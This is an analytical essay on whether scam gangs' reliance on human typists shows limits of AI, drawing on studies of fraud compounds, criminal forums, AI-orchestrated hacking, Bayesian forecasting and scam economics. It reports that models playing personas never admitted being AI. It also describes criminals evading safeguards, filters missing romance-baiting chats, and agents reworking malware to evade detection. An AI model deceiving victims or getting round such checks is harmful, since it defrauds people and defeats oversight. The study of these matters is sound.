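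A comparison between countries could separate the effect of raids from the effect of better models, as the farm studies did with counties and states. New models become available almost everywhere at once, while raids are local. Suppose AI's share of chats rose from 10% to 40% in countries where police had raided heavily, and from 10% to 30% elsewhere. Better models would account for about 20 points of the 30-point rise in the heavily raided countries, and the raids for the other 10.

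Nobody has such figures, and the gangs' movement between countries would distort them anyway. Hornbeck and Naidu checked whether the flood had affected neighboring counties that stayed dry and found little sign that it had. In Southeast Asia the spillover was very large, since bosses, equipment and workers left Cambodia for the countries it would be compared with. An influx of experienced typists could delay automation in those countries, which would make the raids seem to have caused more automation in Cambodia than they did.

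### What Li and Baroud expect

Two people who study the industry made competing predictions in November 2025, shortly after the KK Park raid. Ling Li told Ang that language models "may eventually replace even the subsequent steps" after first contact. Governments had pressed for crackdowns largely because gangs were holding their citizens, and Li feared they might lose interest once gangs needed fewer captives. Police would also have fewer escaped workers to tell them what went on inside the compounds.

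Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst at Interpol, doubted that AI would reduce trafficking. Baroud expected criminal networks to use their established routes for other purposes, so that AI would "simply reshape what we are seeing".

The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Li was talking mainly about who does the scamming and Baroud about what happens to the trafficking networks. AI could take over the typing while traffickers sold people into other kinds of forced work. Li's prediction has no date, so another year of human typists wouldn't refute it. Baroud's would be in doubt if the typing jobs disappeared and the same networks found no other use for the people they traffic.

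A year later, the first signs match neither prediction closely. Blue Dragon, a charity in Vietnam that helps trafficking victims, reported that calls from people trafficked to Cambodia had fallen drastically but not stopped. According to Le, voluntary applicants increasingly fill the jobs that trafficking victims used to do. Forced labour may therefore be declining in parts of the industry while people still do the typing. Police raids are a more likely cause of any decline than AI.

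## Do criminals adopt AI as soon as it works?

The gangs that rebuilt with typists after the raids could have used AI models instead. Their choice is evidence about AI's limits only if gangs usually adopt AI soon after it can do a task well. If they do so within months, a task that people still did in 2026 was probably one that AI did badly, but if they take years, the gangs may have used typists only because they hadn't switched yet.

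### Eager adopters or cautious businesses

*Emerging AI Threats*, by the security company Recorded Future, says criminals "opportunistically embrace the most effective tools" and describes a hypothetical case in which they exploit a capable new AI product as soon as it comes out. The spread of ChatGPT through the compounds fits this view. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about two years later all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said it was part of daily work.

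Another security company, Trend Micro, now called TrendAI, thinks criminals are cautious. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, from 2024, explains their slow pace with three rules:

1. Criminals want an easy life, so they look for the least effort and risk for a given income.
2. A new technology has to be better than what they already use, not just good.
3. They prefer small changes to complete overhauls, because anything unfamiliar adds risk.

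A gang that followed these rules would soon adopt ChatGPT for translation, because it could keep the same workers, desks and scripts. Replacing the workers would be an overhaul, which the gang might put off even if AI were somewhat better. Under both views, then, gangs would quickly adopt AI as an aid, so the fast spread of AI translation can't show which view is right about replacing workers.

Robert McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at TrendAI, gives an older example in Team Cymru's *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes*. When household devices went online, some security researchers expected criminals to hold smart televisions to ransom. But an owner could simply reset the television, so criminals used the devices as extra computers for attacks they already knew how to run.

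Hilt and McArdle also expect criminals to adopt a new technology rapidly once their old business starts paying less and the technology satisfies all three rules, much as happened when cryptocurrency transformed ransomware. They think the trigger for AI agents will be one leading gang showing that agents make money. Until then, the number of typists could stay much the same even as AI steadily improves.

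These rules come from long experience rather than a count of cases, and they can fit almost any outcome. Hilt and McArdle think criminals are ready for a surge because ransomware is succeeding less often. But in the Team Cymru interview, McArdle says ransomware pays so well that criminals have no reason to try anything else. Perhaps both were true at different times, but the rule can't predict much if its own proponents disagree about whether the old method still pays. Romance-baiting scams are a slightly clearer case, since the UN's estimate of at least $88 billion in scam losses for 2025 gives little sign that the old method had stopped paying.

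### What criminals tell each other

The largest body of evidence comes from online forums where criminals trade tools and advice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for terms related to AI and found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the discussions by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 in detail.

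Researchers found that criminals were curious about AI but had changed little about how they worked. Skilled programmers saved some time with it, while beginners still did better with ready-made criminal tools. The researchers found almost no discussion of AI agents running the everyday side of a criminal business, and no market in services that would set them up. Criminals had adopted AI mainly in trades that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as some romance scams and filling websites with text to attract advertising.

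A few people who sold sexual chat under false identities had let an AI model answer customers by itself. One forum user thought a complicated question was enough to expose these bots. Another advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more, since customers now expected chatbots or hired typists. If that advice is right, the spread of AI chat could make proof of a real person more valuable. Some scammers also complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots instead of to them.

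Much of the case for slow adoption rests on the absence of certain posts from criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues reason that criminals who had found a profitable use for agents would have sold it or written guides to it. Yet when discussion of AI-written articles declined after an early peak, they took the decline as a sign that the method worked and people no longer needed to talk about it. The two readings are compatible, because discussion of agents never had an early peak. But they show how hard it is to interpret a lack of posts, and a gang that had automated its chats would have little reason to tell a public forum.

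The researchers don't claim to cover organised crime, and they suspect that more professional fraud happens away from the forums. The University of Edinburgh, where one of them works, says adoption is slow because most cybercriminals lack the skills or resources to innovate. That is less true of the syndicates behind scam compounds, some of which employ AI specialists. The forums are therefore good evidence about small-time criminals but weak evidence about the gangs that employ typists.

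Another survey of forums suggests that the shortage of skills may be easing. In January 2025, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported that many criminals remained sceptical, with a slight shift since its first survey in November 2023. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or team up with people who can use AI, but only a limited number of criminals using generative AI to deceive people.

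### What hackers gave to AI

Some hackers have gone much further. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company detected the activity in mid-September of that year. According to Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself*, AI did 80 to 90% of the work while people mostly supervised. The AI also wrote notes so that a second team could take over.

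But Ciancaglini and Sancho point out in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that state-backed hackers have far more resources than ordinary criminals and pursue long-term aims, so the spies' campaign doesn't show that ordinary criminals want to do the same or could. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal suggesting that such attacks often fail.

The gap between spies and criminals had narrowed by September 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or orchestrated most of the hacking operations in its latest collection, including some by criminals who wanted money. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work after criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

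Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so a broader sample is useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample wasn't random either, because it included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, which is mostly preparation. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered.

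The researchers also gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but low- and mid-skilled users were also asking for more help with live attacks.

Only 6.5% of the banned accounts used AI for a central part of the live work, yet during the year that the study covers, one group of spies had it carry an intrusion through nearly every stage. The choice of tool doesn't explain the difference, because about 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and so did the spies. An observer who judged AI by what most of these hackers did with it would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do the live work.

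Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the spies built around the model, which let it go from one stage to the next without waiting for a person. If so, adoption was slow because most hackers didn't know how to use an ability that AI already had. But some of the 832 may never have got inside a network, and Claude may have refused to help others, so the 6.5% doesn't measure how many hackers could have used AI but didn't.

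### Why hacking moved first

Skilled hackers are expensive. Anthropic describes individuals using AI to run campaigns against several victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Someone who does this avoids paying several specialists, whereas a gang that replaces a captive typist might save a few hundred dollars a month. Even if AI were equally good at both jobs, it would make sense to automate the hacking first.

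A computer can also check much of a hacker's work, such as whether a stolen password opens an account. One Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for security products that detected its software, then rework the software until it was no longer detected. The agents could repeat this as often as necessary without a person judging the result. But an agent playing Elena can't try ten replies on Martin and keep the one that works best. If he goes quiet, it may not find out for days whether he is suspicious or on holiday.

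Hackers could also start with ready-made software. AI companies sell programming agents, and programming is similar enough to hacking that criminals can misuse them. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of what the espionage group built around Claude. The company described the first public example of this way of working in November 2025. By September 2026 it had found the same approach among every class of hacker it investigated, so the approach became widespread in less than a year, at least among the hackers Anthropic noticed.

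Fraud gangs can buy software that drafts replies, but they would need more than that to replace a typist. Gressel and colleagues had to write their own software for the agent in the seven-day trial, and they have kept the code private because criminals could use it. A capable gang that wanted to could build something similar, as the studio behind the dating apps did.

Unlike the first and third of these differences, the lack of quick feedback is relevant to whether AI can build trust. An agent that rarely learns why it lost a victim is harder to improve, and a manager has less reason to rely on it.

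### Long work that AI already does

An intrusion is a better example of long-horizon agency than weeks of friendly chat, because what the agent learns on one machine determines what it can do on the next, and it has to notice when an approach has failed and try another. AI did this in the espionage campaign with only occasional supervision, so it is hard to argue that gangs keep typists because AI can't pursue a goal through many dependent steps.

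Hackers and fraudsters also divide work between people and software differently. In hacking, people choose the target and review the stolen data, while AI does much of the work in between. In fraud, software sometimes sends the greetings, but people handle the long middle stage. The number of steps therefore doesn't seem to be what stops AI, or people would be doing the middle of hacking too.

Intrusions can be very quick, though. In one that Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. This speed doesn't show whether AI could keep Elena's story straight for two months. Breaking into a network also doesn't require noticing doubts that a person like Martin might hide out of politeness.

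Someone could therefore still argue that fraud exposes a narrower weakness, that AI is bad at long dealings with a person whose reactions are delayed and hard to read. Evidence from hacking can't refute that, but it applies only to that kind of work, so it wouldn't justify expecting AI to fail at a long research project where it could check its own results.

### Could gangs get hold of the models?

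Gangs may have kept typists because they couldn't rely on access to a good model. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the "criminal" models on sale in 2025 were mostly commercial ones in disguise. Xanthorox, for example, charged $300 a month for a model that it claimed to run on its own machines, but the evidence suggested that it was passing requests to mainstream models such as Google's. A gang that bought a service like this would still depend on companies that wanted to ban it.

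A ban would also do more damage to an automated gang. A typist who loses a ChatGPT account can open another, and the victims may never notice. If one agent is answering thousands of victims and the AI company cuts off its access, all those conversations stop at once. A gang could protect itself by keeping a second model ready, much as the agent in the seven-day trial switched from Claude to GPT-4o during outages.

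Blocks on users in certain countries seem to have inconvenienced the gangs but not stopped them. Of the 34 insiders, 30 told Gressel and colleagues that workers used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Some gangs may have used the VPNs partly to hide from investigators.

Managers also ruled out Chinese models because they feared Chinese surveillance. According to Team Cymru, some hackers are turning to models such as Alibaba's Qwen because Western police can expect little cooperation from the countries that host them. That would not reassure a scam boss whom China wants to arrest. But the surveillance risk comes from using a Chinese company's online service, and a gang with AI specialists could avoid it by downloading a model and running it on its own computers.

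The models' safeguards are another obstacle. From late 2024, forum users complained that tricks for getting round them often stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the safeguards slow criminals down, even though a determined person can get past them.

But trust-building rarely sets off these safeguards. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters, made by Meta, OpenAI and Google, that developers can use to screen messages. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, and three human experts checked 40% of them. For comparison, the researchers generated tax scams, shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

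| Conversations flagged | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters correctly detected a romance-baiting scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but all of its flags, like those from the other filters, were false alarms. In one conversation, it classified affectionate teasing about awkwardness as harassment. The conversations had around 280 messages each, so a filter that wrongly flagged one message in 1,300 would flag about the same share of conversations.

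The filters probably could not have caught this scam, because they judge messages one at a time and a question about a daughter's exams is harmless by itself. Google's and OpenAI's filters mainly look for abusive language, so they missed the other scams too. Real scam chats might contain more clues than GPT-4.1's imitations. AI companies also have other ways to catch criminals. OpenAI's investigators found several scam networks by looking at what accounts did over time. But a gang would have had little trouble getting a model to write Elena's messages. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 play a human persona and asked them a total of 300 times whether they were AI. None of them ever said yes, although some newer models sometimes do.

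The test left out extraction, the stage where Martin's money comes up. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which used threats and urgency, so a filter might catch a clumsy demand for money too. Safeguards could therefore be one reason to leave extraction to people, but they don't explain well why many more people work on building trust. Hackers ask models for things that AI companies try much harder to block, and they still automated first.

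## How far should this evidence move a forecast?

Fraud gangs may keep their typists because their labour is cheap, because reorganising is risky, or because an AI company could suddenly cut off the gangs' access to its model. Any of these could be true even if AI could do the job well. A forecaster who learns that gangs still use people to build trust therefore needs to ask how much more likely that would be if AI couldn't do the work than if it could.

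Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this question into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the odds are that AI cannot do a task, the likelihood ratio is:

P(evidence | AI cannot do it) / P(evidence | AI can do it)

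The vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, while a ratio of 10 raises a probability of 50% to 91%.

### How much a room of typists shows

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AI cannot build trust, then learns that people still do this work. If AI can't do it, people must, so the probability that people still do it is 1. If AI can do it, suppose that probability is 0.7. Nobody has measured the 0.7, and all the probabilities in these examples are illustrative.

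The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, which raises the chance that AI cannot do the task from 50% to only 59%.

Plausible assumptions can easily give a figure like 0.7. For outsiders to learn that a capable AI has replaced typists, switching has to be worthwhile for a gang, the gang has to reorganise, and somebody has to discover the change and report it. If the chances of these three steps are 70%, 70% and 60%, the chance of all three is about 29%, which leaves about a 71% chance that outsiders still see people doing the typing.

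The result depends heavily on this number:

| Chance of still seeing people if AI can do the task | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AI cannot do it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.11 | 9 | 90% |

A sceptic about AI who cites the typists to justify 90% confidence has to accept the last row, in which a capable AI would visibly have taken over 89% of the time. Each of the three chances would then have to be about 96%, which is hard to defend for any of them. Small changes in the price of a model or the ransom for a captive can reverse the cost comparison, gangs have good reasons to delay an overhaul, and interviews with former typists are likely to miss a gang that no longer uses any typists.

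Finding typists in more compounds supports the sceptic's view less than it seems to, because the compounds aren't independent evidence. If they were, ten of them would raise the view's probability from 50% to 97%. But gangs recruit from the same pool of workers and use the same few models, so if cheap labour explains the typists in one compound, it probably explains them in the other nine. In the extreme case where all ten share one reason, the nine after the first add nothing, and the probability stays at 59%.

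The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone impressed by the seven-day trial might start with only a 20% chance that AI can't build trust. With the same ratio, the evidence about the typists would raise that to 26%.

### How much one automated operation shows

Now suppose an investigator finds an operation where AI seems to do the task alone. Let the chance of such a finding be 0.3 if AI can do the task and 0.02 if it can't. The second figure is above zero because the investigator might overlook a hidden worker, or the gang might be using a bad chatbot without noticing how many victims it loses.

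The ratio is now 15 in favour of the view that AI can do the task, so a forecaster who started at 50% should move to 94%. (Strictly, a 2% chance of a false discovery means that the chance of seeing people if AI can't do the task is 0.98, not 1. That lowers the earlier 59% to 58%.)

The two results differ so much because gangs may have many reasons not to use a capable AI, whereas an incapable one can hardly do the job. An operation that AI runs successfully therefore gives a lower bound on what AI can do, but gangs' continued use of human typists doesn't give an upper bound.

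This also means that when the two kinds of evidence conflict, evidence that AI did the job outweighs evidence that people still do it. A forecaster who learned both that AI ran one operation and that people still did the same job in another would multiply the odds by 15 and then by 0.7. The chance that AI can do the task would then be 91%, only three points lower than with the first fact alone.

The discovery has to be reliable, though. If the chance of a false discovery were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the forecaster would reach only 75%. Anthropic is unlikely to be wrong that Claude wrote the messages in GTG-15001, the dating-app case, but a software seller's claim that its bot needs no staff deserves much less weight.

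The lower bound also applies only to the task that AI was seen doing. In GTG-15001, that task was friendly text conversation over a two-week window, with fixed stages and customers who paid by the message. The 94% doesn't apply to playing Elena for seven weeks, and still less to persuading Martin to hand over his savings.

### From friendly chat to long work

Most forecasters care about romance scams only as evidence of whether AI is weak at long tasks in general. Having to generalize from scams to other long tasks weakens the evidence further.

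Suppose an AI that is weak at long work would certainly fail at trust-building, and an AI that is good at long work would still have a 40% chance of failing for some other reason, such as flirting badly. If AI is good at long work, the chance of seeing typists is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.82. The likelihood ratio is only 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22, so seeing typists raises the chance that AI is weak at long work from 50% to 55%.

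Even that is generous, because weeks of friendly chat may not require much long-horizon agency. If an AI that was weak at long tasks still had a 50% chance of managing the chat, the fact that gangs still employ typists would raise the probability to only 51%.

The dating apps have the same problem. With these numbers, seeing AI run the conversations on its own would raise the chance that it is good at long work from 50% to only 54%. The apps are strong evidence that AI can keep a chat going, but weak evidence that it can debug a complex system for a week.

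### Old news about new models

Evidence about staffing also reaches forecasters late. The table compares the dates of the main evidence with the models involved.

| Evidence | When it happened | AI involved | When it was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' accounts of AI in compounds | Late 2024 to 2025 | ChatGPT, helping typists | December 2025 |
| Seven-day trust trial | Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o | December 2025 |
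| Advertisements for chatters in Poipet | Earlier in 2026 | ChatGPT, helping staff | July 2026 |
| Dating apps in GTG-15001 | April 2026 | Claude, but not the Fable or Mythos models | September 2026 |

Some of the delay is unavoidable because trafficked workers have to reach safety before they can talk, and researchers then need time to compare their accounts. Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to the big AI companies in August 2025, four months before the paper appeared. AI companies can be quicker because they don't have to wait for workers to escape.

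Gangs also take time to change how they work, which adds a delay before there is anything to report. A gang can give its typists ChatGPT in an afternoon, but replacing them with AI could take months. In October 2025, OpenAI observed that the groups it had banned were repeatedly fitting AI into their existing ways of working instead of designing new ones around it.

Suppose a gang takes three months to try a new model and six more to reorganise. A witness gets out six months later, and researchers need another nine months to find the witness, finish their interviews and publish. That adds up to 24 months, so gangs could have started replacing typists with a model in early 2025, and the first account from inside a compound might not appear until early 2027.

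A year-old account of typists could be well out of date, because models change a lot in that time. At the rate in METR's latest results, the length of task that AI can finish grows tenfold in a year, though its conversation may not improve as fast.

A forecaster can discount old evidence that AI couldn't do a job, since AI may have become able to do it. Suppose gangs' use of human typists in early 2025 justified a 59% chance that AI couldn't do their job then. If there is a 50% chance that AI has since overcome any such limit, the chance that it still can't do the job is about 30%. Old evidence that AI could do something needs a much smaller discount, because even if newer models refuse the work more often, a gang can keep using an open model it has already downloaded.

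### Why scam emails are so implausible

Better evidence would come from behaviour that changes as soon as conversations cost scammers little. One candidate is how carefully scammers choose whom to talk to. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains this selectiveness with a simple model.

A website that collects emails offering a share of some hidden fortune found that 51% of them mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Scammers could name any country, but naming one so closely associated with fraud helps them find the people most likely to fall for the scam. Sending the email takes almost no work, while corresponding with people who reply takes a lot. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have wasted the scammer's time by becoming suspicious later. Those who still reply are unusually gullible, and so worth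 the effort.

In the model, a fraction *d* of the population would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of these people brings a net gain of *G*, and each person who is pursued but doesn't pay costs *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, for example, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When pursuing everyone doesn't pay, the scammer has to choose. Suppose the scammer can rank people by how promising they look and pursue those above some cut-off. Let *t* be the share of potential payers above the cut-off and *f* the share of everyone else above it. The expected profit from a population of *N* people is:

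*N* × (*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*)

A lower cut-off brings in more payers but also more time-wasters, and each further reduction brings in more time-wasters for every payer. The scammer should keep lowering it until the next few people would cost as much as they bring in. At that point:

change in *t* / change in *f* = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

The right-hand side is large when payers are rare or conversation is expensive, and the scammer then has to be very selective. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people would pay, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer's ranking puts a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. The best strategy is to pursue only 34% of the potential payers and 1.3% of everyone else. The scammer passes up the other two-thirds of potential payers because finding them would mean talking to too many people who wouldn't pay.

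### When follow-up costs almost nothing

The table below uses the same formula to work out what happens as conversation gets cheaper. The first row is Herley's example, and the other two change only the cost of pursuing someone. In each row, the population is 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 would pay.

| Cost of pursuing someone | Payers pursued | Others pursued | Share of those pursued who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
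| One-ninth of the gain | 340 | 1,290 | 21% |
| A tenth of that | 800 | 16,700 | 4.6% |
| A hundredth of that | 980 | 61,600 | 1.6% |

As the cost falls, the scammer finds nearly three times as many victims but talks to 38 times as many people. Most of the new conversations produce no victim, but they cost too little to deter the scammer. If the cost fell to zero, the best strategy would be to pursue everybody, as spammers already do.

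Schneier and Raghavan applied this reasoning to language models in 2023. They expected chatbots to deceive more people because many who would laugh at a Nigerian prince email might still fall for a subtler and more flexible approach. Scammers would no longer need an absurd opening to put off skeptical people.

Romance-baiting gangs screen people too, but through early conversation instead of an absurd email. Gressel and colleagues say they do this because building trust takes so much time and labour. If an agent could build that trust for a dollar or two, a gang would have much less reason to drop Martin in the first week for being poor or wary.

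For at least one short scam, the cost of using AI is already close to zero. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten current AI models played someone giving away garden furniture who asks for a delivery fee in advance. The fee was $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. The same models played four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides of the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models.

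If each conversation cost about 1.5 cents and each success brought in $70, talking to everyone would be profitable under Herley's condition if one person in 4,600 paid. With a human typist who cost $1 per conversation, one in 70 would have to pay.

Squire's payment rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, since the buyers were AI models that were instructed to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. Most of the successful conversations also reached payment within three or four turns, so their cost is a poor guide to the cost of playing Elena for seven weeks. But it does show that the price of conversation now hardly matters for some scams. Models' refusal to take part may be a bigger obstacle. Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations, while eight of the others played the seller in almost every one.

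Cheap conversation also helps small gangs survive bad luck. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. The money runs out before the first success about 60% of the time. At two cents an attempt, the same money would pay for 500,000 attempts, and the scammer would almost certainly succeed at least once before it ran out.

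Scammers would still do some screening, however. If senior staff still make the final push for money, their time stays expensive, so a gang would have to choose which targets to pass to them. Screening would then move from the first few days to the end of trust-building.

Some apparent victims are also traps, like the AI systems that talked to scammers for weeks. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* points out that a scammer who mistakes a real victim for such a system loses a payment, but one who mistakes the system for a victim may lose a bank account that many other frauds depend on. As these traps become more common, screening victims carefully could remain worthwhile even if chatting with them cost nothing.

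Researchers could test Herley's prediction with decoys who differ only in wealth, wariness and how often they reply, counting how many days scammers keep talking to each kind. If scammers used to drop poor targets after three days and now stayed with them for a month, their conversations would almost certainly have become cheaper. But the cause might be an influx of cheap workers after a crackdown elsewhere, so the researchers would need other evidence to show that it was AI.

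### Four things worth counting

Tests such as METR's and the Remote Labor Index measure AI's ability more directly than gangs' staffing does, but they don't test whether AI can deal with a wary person for weeks. Regularly counting four things that gangs do would help to fill that gap.

**Chats per worker.** If AI takes over more of the conversation, each typist should be able to handle more victims. Existing figures, such as the dozens of conversations at once that Malwarebytes reports and Koorimannil's 100, can't show a trend because they come from different places and may count different things. Charities could ask every survivor they interview the same question, such as how many people the survivor exchanged at least ten messages with on their last full day of work. Police could count the same thing on seized computers. The figure would mislead if gangs moved to shorter and shallower relationships,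 so charities and police would need to publish the average length of a conversation with it.

**Advertisements and pay for chatters and closers.** If AI were replacing chatters, who type the messages, but not closers, who take the money, advertisements for chatters should become rarer while pay for good closers rises. Researchers who monitor recruitment channels on Telegram could track both. OpenAI could add figures from gangs' staff records, like those it found in the Poipet case, without naming anyone. These records would be more reliable than advertisements, which may promise wages that nobody receives. The number of advertisements can also rise because workers keep escaping, or fall because Telegram closed a channel. Comparing advertisements for chatters with those for closers reduces these problems, because a crackdown should affect both.

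The most direct measure is **the share of conversations run by machine**, and AI companies are in the best position to collect it. For every fraud they report, they could give the share of messages to victims that no person approved, with separate figures for first contact, trust-building and extraction. OpenAI's account of Date Bait lacked this figure. The companies would also have to agree on whether tapping a suggested reply, as the workers in GTG-15001 did, counts as approval. Like the companies' existing reports, the figure would miss some frauds, especially those by gangs that run open models on their own computers.

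Reply patterns across the day could help show whether people are doing the typing, because typists sleep, eat, change shifts and slow down when many victims write at once. Messaging companies could look for these patterns without reading any messages, and researchers could look for them in chats that victims chose to share. But simple versions of this test are easy to fool. The agent in the seven-day trial waited for random periods before it answered, simulated typing and went offline overnight. A team of people working shifts could also keep one persona replying at all hours, which would look automated.

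Researchers could run a better test by having 30 decoys, all talking to the same gang, write within the same minute. A human typist would fall behind, and the last decoys might wait half an hour for a reply. Software could answer them all on its usual schedule, unless its designers had made it imitate an overworked person. The researchers would need to repeat the test at different hours, and they might not know whether all 30 decoys had reached the same worker.

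These measures would be more useful together, because each has several possible causes:

| What changes | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Chats per worker and the machine-run share rise; advertisements for chatters fall; closers' pay rises | AI is replacing typists but not closers |
| Chats per worker rise; advertisements for chatters hold steady | Gangs are using AI to reach more victims with the same staff |
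| Chatters' pay falls; the machine-run share stays low | Cheap labour is delaying automation |
| All advertisements fall; chats per worker and the machine-run share barely change | The industry has shrunk or moved out of sight |

Regular figures would also make typists better evidence of AI's limits if AI can't do their job. The 0.7 in the first calculation is high because outsiders don't know whether a given gang could save money with AI, has tried it or has already switched. Suppose researchers had figures only a month old on a gang whose workers had become expensive, and which had its own AI specialists and dependable access to a good model. The chance that such a gang would still use typists if AI could replace them might be 0.2. Finding typists there would raise the chance that AI can't do the job from 50% to 83%.
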